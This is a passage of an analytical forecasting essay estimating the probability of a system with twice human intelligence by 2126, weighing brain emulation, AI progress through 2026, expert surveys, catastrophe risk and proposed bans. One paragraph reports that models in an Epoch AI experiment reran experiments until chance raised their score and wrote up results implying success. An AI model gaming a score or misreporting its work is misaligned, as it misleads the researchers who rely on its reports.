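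The makers might not be able to choose whom to emulate at first, because the generic emulation that Schons expects wouldn't have any particular person's talents. Scanning also destroys the brain, so the most able people would have to agree to it, most likely to be done after they die.

### Whether copying a brain leads to a better one

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because its users can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Having children does not, because, as he points out, getting better at sex doesn't make the children more intelligent. He says that brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. People can make a copy more accurate only until it matches the original.

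He still expects emulation to help people find an extendible method. Emulated researchers could work faster or in large groups, their makers could modify them, and scientists could use them to learn how thinking works. But he concedes that some other path would have to supplement emulation. If emulated researchers simply design a better machine-learning system, that counts as a success for the AI route, which they sped up but which might have succeeded without them. Including it under emulation as well would count it twice.

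People could build a working emulation without knowing what to change in it to make it more intelligent. Sotala gives the example of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Enlarging it would require changing the structure of the emulated brain rather than adding memory chips to the computer, because differences in working memory between people may depend on how well their brains separate relevant information from irrelevant.

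Adding neurons might not be enough either. The survey repeats Yudkowsky's argument that if a bigger brain were all it took, evolution would have got from chimpanzees to humans much sooner, because brain size responds quickly to natural selection. But a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a modest increase in size can produce an enormous gain in ability if the organisation also improves.

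An emulation would be far easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could read the state of every neuron at every moment, change one thing, compare the result with an untouched copy, and then undo the change. Such experiments could show how memory and decisions arise from circuits, which Zanichelli and colleagues say is the kind of insight that attracts many scientists to the field. Ten machines running at five times human speed could complete 500 trials in a decade, each covering one simulated year.

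However, 500 trials is a small number for a system with trillions of connections. Even small chemical changes can make a person learn worse, so most untested edits would probably do harm. Some harm would appear only after months of learning, so the trials have to be long. Governments might also forbid experiments on what could be a conscious person.

### How much room there is above the human level

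Even a skilled editor could not make an emulation twice as capable if people were already close to the limits of intelligence. Like Chalmers, Sotala thinks this is unlikely, because many of the brain's apparent limits have nothing to do with what makes thinking useful. The birth canal limits the size of the head, the brain uses a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and larger brains need a growing share of their volume for wiring. An emulation is not limited by the size of a skull or the energy a body can supply.

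The survey also identifies a specific ability to improve, which is working out mentally how a situation will develop. People seem to manage only about three causes and six steps when they do this. One professor used only inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, and he was fairly accurate. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, partly because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close failing factories. A mind that could handle ten causes at once might have included the government's reluctance.

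Taking more causes into account would help with some tasks more than others. Small errors grow as a weather forecast reaches further ahead, and a better forecaster can't do much about missing measurements. Sotala concludes that such limits are real but leave plenty of room to exceed human ability. That makes a doubling in quality possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the right edits to the emulation. Someone who puts the chance below 10% would need a reason to think that decades of experiments on a fully readable brain must fail. Someone who puts it above 50% would need to be confident that researchers, who have so far struggled to copy even a worm's brain, will understand the human brain well enough to redesign it.

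### Why Thorstad's objections matter less for one doubling

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves until they are perhaps thousands of times as intelligent as people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, compared with less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by using far more money and labour.

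The chip industry still achieved roughly 20 doublings over that period, though, and a twice-human system needs only one. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. By his arithmetic, if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold but only 35 to double.

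He also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. That would end an explosion early, but engineers could still double the speed of the process by making the improvable nine-tenths run 2.25 times as fast. The physical limits he describes, such as overheating and transistors only about ten atoms wide, would also hinder a thousandfold gain more than a twofold one.

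Diminishing returns could still prevent a doubling in quality if they set in early enough. Chalmers considers a case in which one generation of machines is 10% better than the last, the next only 5% better, and the next 2.5%. Assuming that quality has a unit in which these percentages make sense, the gains add up like this:

| First improvement | Each later improvement | Final level | When it doubles |
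|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half the previous one | 1.21 times the start | Never |
| 10% | Nine-tenths of the previous one | 2.65 times the start | 12th improvement |
| 50% | Half the previous one | 2.38 times the start | 3rd improvement |

Two of these cases include a doubling, though none is an explosion. To rule out a doubling, a sceptic has to argue that the first edits to an emulated brain would bring small gains and that later gains would shrink quickly. This might be true if evolution has already found most of the easy improvements, but it is less likely if evolution couldn't use many of them because they needed a bigger skull or more food.

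### How many years are left

All of these chances fall if the emulation arrives close to the deadline. In the main version of Sandberg's model, about 93% of the emulations that arrive by 2126 do so by 2100, compared with about 35% in the exponential version.

Suppose an emulation built by 2100 has a 90% chance of leading to a doubling in speed by 2126 and a 30% chance of leading to a doubling in quality. For an emulation built later, suppose the chances are 60% and 5%. The overall chances are then 88% for speed and 28% for quality with the main version's dates, and about 71% and 14% with the exponential version's dates. The exponential version's later dates halve the chance for quality but lower the chance for speed by only about a fifth, because building a faster computer takes much less time than learning how to improve a mind.

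## Whether AI will get there without brain emulation

Most of the probability of a system with twice human intelligence now comes from AI designed without copying a brain. The earlier estimates were a 45% chance of a working human emulation by 2126 and an 88% chance of then doubling its speed, which give the emulation route about a 40% chance. If AI has an 80% chance of reaching human level and a 95% chance of then reaching double speed, its route has a 76% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, which would fall to 76% without emulation and to 40% without AI.

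AI research also has far more people and money than emulation does. If AI reaches human level first, it might do the research that makes emulation possible, and emulation would then add nothing to the total probability.

### What AI had done by December 2026

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof shows that solutions can "blow up", with speeds growing to infinity, when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the work took 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023.

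On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are very hard even to approximate. For example, when splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, guaranteeing even a slightly better result than the standard method does is as hard as solving such problems exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, at first found the paper almost unreadable and called its central construction "alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified the proof before any person understood it.

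On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products, and each product uses one number from every row and column. The only difference is that the determinant subtracts half of the products instead of adding them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 products, but a well-known shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

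Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away. Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis a few days earlier, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and the news came out the day after the dinner.

People had already posed all of these questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points are fair, and Ord's matters most for the quality measure.

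### Easy questions and open-ended work

The same systems still fail at some things that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong and that at least three out of four people could answer. The final exam has 136 questions, each with three close variants.

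On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter test. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did better because nearly all its errors were on a few questions it almost never got right. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from such questions and half from inconsistency.

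Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with mathematical ones. For one Google model, going from low to high effort raised the strict score by 42 points on mathematical questions and 3 on visual ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of intuitive visual reasoning, similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

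These results don't show that people are more reliable. A single person answered 90.8% of the exam's original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on one try, and nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. The selection also favoured people, because the questions had to trip up a model and be easy for most humans. On another test of where objects are in a scene after something moves, *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat people 94% to 87% on comparisons such as which object is closer, and 86% to 71% on whether things are within a certain distance. These margins are only rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

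Open-ended research is a more serious weakness, because the fastest forecasts depend on AI doing it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a human-developed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

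Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied they had succeeded. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still didn't match its results, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea. This was only one research problem, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

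METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found a similar split. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

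### Which kinds of doubling AI has achieved

By each of the four measures, AI has at least doubled human ability in some narrow fields, but not across the board:

| Measure | Where AI meets it | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Proving theorems, short programming tasks | Work in general, because no system matches a person in all areas |
| Output | Some writing and programming, at far below an expert's price | Most whole occupations |
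| Task length | Mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades | Year-long projects that need judgement along the way |
| Quality | Chess and Go, and arguably proving theorems | Designing research, judging arguments, some visual tasks |

The output measure requires success across many occupations, and AI can't yet do all the work of even one small office. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded "not yet". Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't be his video editor.

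The length of task that AI can complete depends on whether the task comes from a test or from ordinary work. In May 2026 the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded 80% of the time at those that take a skilled person about three hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At the same success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while much of a real project is working out what to do. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that task lengths on a benchmark chart apply to ordinary work, but it doesn't show that the real figure has stopped rising.

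### What forecasters expect

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters answer the same kinds of questions every few weeks. The 80% figure used earlier for artificial general intelligence before 2100 comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results.

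The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it happens at all, with a median date of 2047. Like the 2064 in Sandberg's model of emulation, these dates are conditional on success. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

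A system that only just met the panel's definition would be too expensive to satisfy the output measure. It could cost five times as much as a person for the same work, but the output measure allows only half as much as a person, so its cost would have to fall tenfold. That would take about six to eight years if computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Someone who expects the panel's system by 2100 should therefore be nearly as confident of a doubling in output by 2126, unless computing soon stops getting cheaper.

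The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those who received an invitation. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

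This 69-year gap is very hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. Both questions also told people to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. And before the question about all occupations, people considered several specific jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job probably brings to mind obstacles that people wouldn't think of when asked about "every task".

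The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the researchers were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and they put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while the half asked for probabilities for particular years put them 34 years away. The method of combining answers can also change the result. The Effective Altruism Forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* analyses expert surveys and reports that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

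The wording effects suggest that most researchers have no settled date and work one out when asked. For this reason alone, a single survey date could easily be wrong by several decades. Surveys are therefore poor evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2035 or 2060. They are better evidence about whether it will arrive by 2126, because even the wording that produced the latest dates yielded a chance of slightly over 50% by then.

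### From human level to far beyond it

AI Impacts asked 282 of the researchers in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then estimated how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

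If human-level AI arrives in 2050, 76 years remain before the deadline. On these answers, the chance of a vastly better system by then is at least 60%. It would be about 90% if each later thirty-year period also brought a 60% chance. Multiplying by the panel's 80% gives a range of 48% to 72%. This calculation is rough, because different people answered the two surveys and some may think that a system not built within thirty years never will be. A doubling is also a much smaller improvement than "vastly better". But the question counted vastly cheaper machines as vastly better, so the answers fit the output measure well but are weaker evidence about quality.

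Another 299 researchers judged the argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years if it did nearly all research. Their median answer was about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct.

### Patel, Erdil and the next few years

Patel had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

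His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, which he thinks AI research will repeat. Mathematicians value a new theory more than a list of proofs because they want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want cheaper training or better models, which a computer can measure. According to Patel, much past progress in AI came from persistently trying combinations of existing ideas, which is what current systems do best.

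He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

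The critic Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since a system can raise a badly chosen score without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Epoch AI's experiment supports Wu, at least for now, because the models had a clear score to improve and raised it partly by exploiting chance.

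Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil considers a loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed supply of chips and data, which produces still better AI. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that this loop leads to extreme superintelligence within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Some others are close to Kokotajlo, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

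This dispute is very important for anyone planning for 2028, but it matters much less for a forecast to 2126. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves 86 years to build a system of about twice human intelligence. If full automation came 50 years later than that, the remaining 36 years would still be long enough.

### How past forecasts fared

Early forecasts predicted human-level AI too soon. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Recent forecasts about specific tests have more often been too cautious. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to be among the milestones that took longest, but it took less than three years.

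The expert panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, but the forecast was still about five years too late.

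People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts. Epoch AI checked the forecasts that 421 people had made for 2025. Half of these people expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional security puzzles | 62% | 82% |
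| Yearly revenue rate of three leading AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate at predicting the next year's test scores. Accurate score predictions therefore don't show which group is right about human-level AI, because people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean.

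Longer-range forecasts have changed a great deal. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, although that was two years later than it had been a year before. Forecasts that change this much are a poor guide to dates, but the recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress, so they don't support scepticism.

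### What a sceptic must now believe

Giving AI a 20% chance of producing a twice-human system by 2126 implies an average chance of only about 2% a decade (1 − 0.8^0.1). Even Erdil, who is more cautious than Kokotajlo in their debate, gives a 50% chance of full automation in the next 14 years. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think progress will stall for most of a century.

Weak visual perception is unlikely to be that reason. On the visual part of Kelly and colleagues' exam, Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict standard in 30.5% of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, met it in 62.4%.

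A better reason for doubt is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can quickly check a choice of research direction or a business strategy, and a system that learns from human opinions about such things might not get far beyond the people who hold them. But people learn judgement from slow and unclear feedback, so some method of learning it exists. The sceptic has to believe that nobody will find in the next hundred years a method that works for machines, even with help from AI that is already better than people at mathematics. An interruption or a loss of investment could also stop the work, but either would have to last for decades.

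Doubt about a doubling is easier to defend for quality than for speed or output. Because the quality measure covers virtually all cognitive tasks, a few fields where judgement can't be trained far beyond the human level would prevent a doubling. Someone could accept that machines will do most jobs faster and more cheaply by 2060 and still give a doubling in quality only a 25% chance by 2126. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their experiment with other inventions. If AI in the 2040s still can't match a new human research idea, despite decades more computing power, this position will look much stronger.

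## What pessimistic assumptions do to the whole estimate

A complete estimate has to combine emulation, AI and the chance that something stops the work on both. It needs four inputs:

- N: the probability that no interruption stops the work before someone succeeds.
- E: the probability that someone emulates a human brain by 2126, if nothing interrupts the work.
- S: the probability that someone then doubles the emulation's ability by 2126.
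- A: the probability that AI designed without copying a brain reaches twice the human level by 2126, again without an interruption.

The emulation route succeeds with probability E × S. If the two routes are independent, the earlier formula for several routes, multiplied by N, gives the probability of a twice-human system:

N × [1 − (1 − E×S)(1 − A)]

The rest of this calculation is an illustration using the speed measure, with N at 0.9, E at 0.5, S at 0.8 and A at 0.85. Out of 1,000 equally plausible futures, an interruption ends the work in 100. AI succeeds in 85% of the other 900, which is 765. In the 135 futures where AI fails, the emulation route succeeds 40% of the time, which adds 54. The total is 819 futures, or 82%.

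These inputs roughly match the earlier estimates of 45% for a working emulation and 76% for AI that reaches double speed. E and A have to be a little higher here because the earlier figures already allowed for interruptions, which N now covers separately.

Here is what happens when a pessimist lowers the inputs, first one at a time and then all together:

| Change | Both routes (speed) | Emulation only (speed) |
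|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| E from 0.5 to 0.1 | 78% | 7% |
| S from 0.8 to 0.3 | 79% | 14% |
| N from 0.9 to 0.7 | 64% | 28% |
| A from 0.85 to 0.2 | 47% | 36% |
| All four | 16% | 2% |

Doubts about emulation used to decide the answer for people who saw no other convincing route. If emulation is the only route, lowering E from 0.5 to 0.1 removes four-fifths of the probability. When AI is included, the same change matters only in the 135 futures in 1,000 where AI fails. Emulation succeeds in 11 of those instead of 54, so the total falls by 43. Sandberg's scenarios put the probability of emulation by 2126 between 46% and 75%, and across that range the total varies only from 81% to 85%.

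Emulation becomes important again for someone who also doubts AI. With A at 0.2, lowering E from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the estimate from 47% to 24%.

Lowering E or S cannot bring the total below 76.5%, the figure for AI alone. To get below 50% by changing one input, a sceptic would have to lower A to about 0.26 or N to about 0.55. The fully pessimistic estimate of 16% requires low values for all four inputs. It is still eight times the 2% for emulation alone, and nearly all of the difference comes from a 20% chance that AI succeeds.

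Values of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for S are fairly ordinary if intelligence is measured by quality, although 0.2 would be very low for A if it were measured by speed. Someone who uses both values and leaves N and E unchanged gets an estimate of 29%. Changing the measure from speed to quality can therefore lower the estimate more than any single pessimistic assumption in the table.

### An obstacle that defeats both routes

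The formula treats the routes as independent, but some hidden obstacle might block both. For example, if Penrose is right about physics, no ordinary computer could run either kind of system. A 10% chance of such an obstacle multiplies the result by 0.9, which lowers the main estimate from 82% to 74% and the fully pessimistic one from 16% to 14%.

This is correct only if E, S and A are the probabilities when there is no obstacle. A forecaster who already had the obstacle in mind when choosing 0.85 for A and 0.4 for the emulation route has to raise both numbers first. If AI always fails in a tenth of the futures, it must succeed in about 94% of the others to reach 85% overall, and emulation must succeed in about 44% of them to reach 40%. The combined estimate is then a little over 78%, so the obstacle lowers the estimate by less than four percentage points instead of eight.

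### Catastrophes before anyone succeeds

Setting N at 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of an interruption, which can be checked against forecasts of global catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The chance of one caused by AI falls to 2% if progress is slow.

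Opinions differed more in the institute's 2022 tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Their track records don't help much in choosing between them, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

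Most of these catastrophes would not be interruptions, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might delay the work by only a decade or two. Governments built some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population.

A catastrophe also lowers the estimate only if it happens before anyone builds the system. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Many of the disasters that AI might cause in that scenario would therefore happen after someone had built a twice-human system, at least by the speed measure. If such a system destroyed civilisation in 2060, the forecast that someone would build it would still have come true.

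Suppose there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, half of all catastrophes come before anyone succeeds, and a third of those stop the work until 2126. The chance of an interruption from this cause is then 2.5%. The two fractions are guesses, but doubling both would raise the chance to only 10%. A forecaster probably has to expect a ban to justify an N of 0.7.

### What it would take to ban the work for a century

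In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. The official summary defines superintelligence to include AI systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers human-level AI, so the law would forbid a general system before it reached twice human intelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

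*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. But *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain. Sanders was still pressing for a ban in December, and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It would be rash to assume that no major country will pass such a law over a century.

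A law in one country would not count as an interruption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a ban, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard a ban would be.

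Their draft treaty starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training an AI model with more than 10^24 operations, slightly below what many leading models had used by 2025. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, search for existing ones, and punish violations with sanctions or, in the worst case, disrupt the project directly.

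Even perfect control of chips would gradually stop working, because better algorithms let people do more with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a leading model now takes 100,000 chips. For the same job, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year (100,000 ÷ 3^8 ≈ 15), or after a little over two years if it fell by a factor of 60.

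A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict research as well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing past improvements in algorithms had needed and concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically. Governments would have to check what researchers were doing, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways they might try. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview many of them. But interviews would be much less useful once AI could do the research itself.

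Some failures would be almost impossible to undo. Barnett counts further progress in algorithms among them, because people can't be made to forget a discovery. Dangerous models would also be almost impossible to eliminate. The largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

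A ban that worked well in any one year could still easily fail over a century. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 100 years would be 13% (0.98^100). The yearly risk would have to be below 0.7% for the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long. Barnett offers the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals, and the first of them was in force for 15 years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. One such violator of an AI ban could be enough for a twice-human system to be built.

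Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last only until people can build superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades, and they admit that it may not last even that long. If governments lifted the ban in 2080, developers would still have 46 years to build the system.

A short pause would matter even less to a forecast for 2126. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stops its research while its computing power keeps growing. When research resumes, the company has more computing power than before and passes the next milestones faster. Suppose its computing power doubles every year, and it pauses for two years just as it was about to start work on a milestone five years away. On the paper's scale, the milestone requires 2^5 − 1, or 31, units of research. The company misses the first 3 units during the pause and reaches the milestone about seven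 weeks late (log₂ 35 ≈ 5.13 years). The delay would be much longer if the pause also stopped chip production.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a worldwide ban before anyone succeeds, and a 2% yearly chance that the ban collapses. The chance of a ban that lasts the century is 6.6%. Adding 2.5% for catastrophes gives about 9%, so N is roughly 0.9. For N to be 0.7 with the same chance of a worldwide ban, the yearly risk of collapse would have to be only about 0.6%. That is possible, but assuming it requires far more confidence in the treaty than its designers express.

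A ban that covered only AI would lower A, not N, because people could still work on emulation. If it reduced A to zero for the whole century, the estimate would be the 36% for emulation alone. But chip controls could affect emulation too. By the earlier estimate, running one human emulation would take at least 10,000 H100s, far above the treaty's limit of 16, so its makers could hardly keep it secret.

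### When the formula itself may be wrong

A sceptic might reject the whole formula and prefer an argument that makes the probability one in a million. But unless the sceptic is certain, the 82% estimate still counts for something. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of being right, and the one-in-a-million argument a 90% chance, should calculate

0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.082

or about 8%. This is the reasoning behind Ord and colleagues' formula for model error, with a second complete model in place of a guess about what happens if the first one fails.

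As with that formula, nearly all of the result comes from the model that the sceptic thinks is probably wrong, so it depends mainly on how likely the sceptic thinks the higher estimate is to be right. If the sceptic gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right, the overall probability is 0.8%. To bring the overall probability down to one in 100,000, the sceptic would have to give it less than a one in 90,000 chance.

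There is no standard way to choose these weights, and someone could abuse the method by inventing a model with a high estimate and demanding that it get a 10% weight. The 82% estimate should be taken more seriously than such a model because forecasts and recent progress support its largest input. Someone who disagrees should say which of the four inputs is wrong, since lowering all of them to the pessimistic values still gives 16%.

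### Which average to use

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Alex Bates wrote for a forecasting contest, uses a different kind of average and gets a much lower probability that AI, once built, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. That isn't the same as the probability of building a twice-human system, but the dispute over the mathematics applies to both.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the dangers of AI. They gave a probability for each of six steps towards catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. For example, the average was 97% for strong incentives to build and use the systems, and 57% for a system gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

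Bates thought these single numbers hid how much people disagreed. So a computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%. A low answer at one step can lower the product far more than a high answer at another can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product is 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

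Bates then summarised the 5,000 results by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back into a probability, which came to 1.6%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so one tiny number can lower it much more than it would lower an ordinary (arithmetic) mean.

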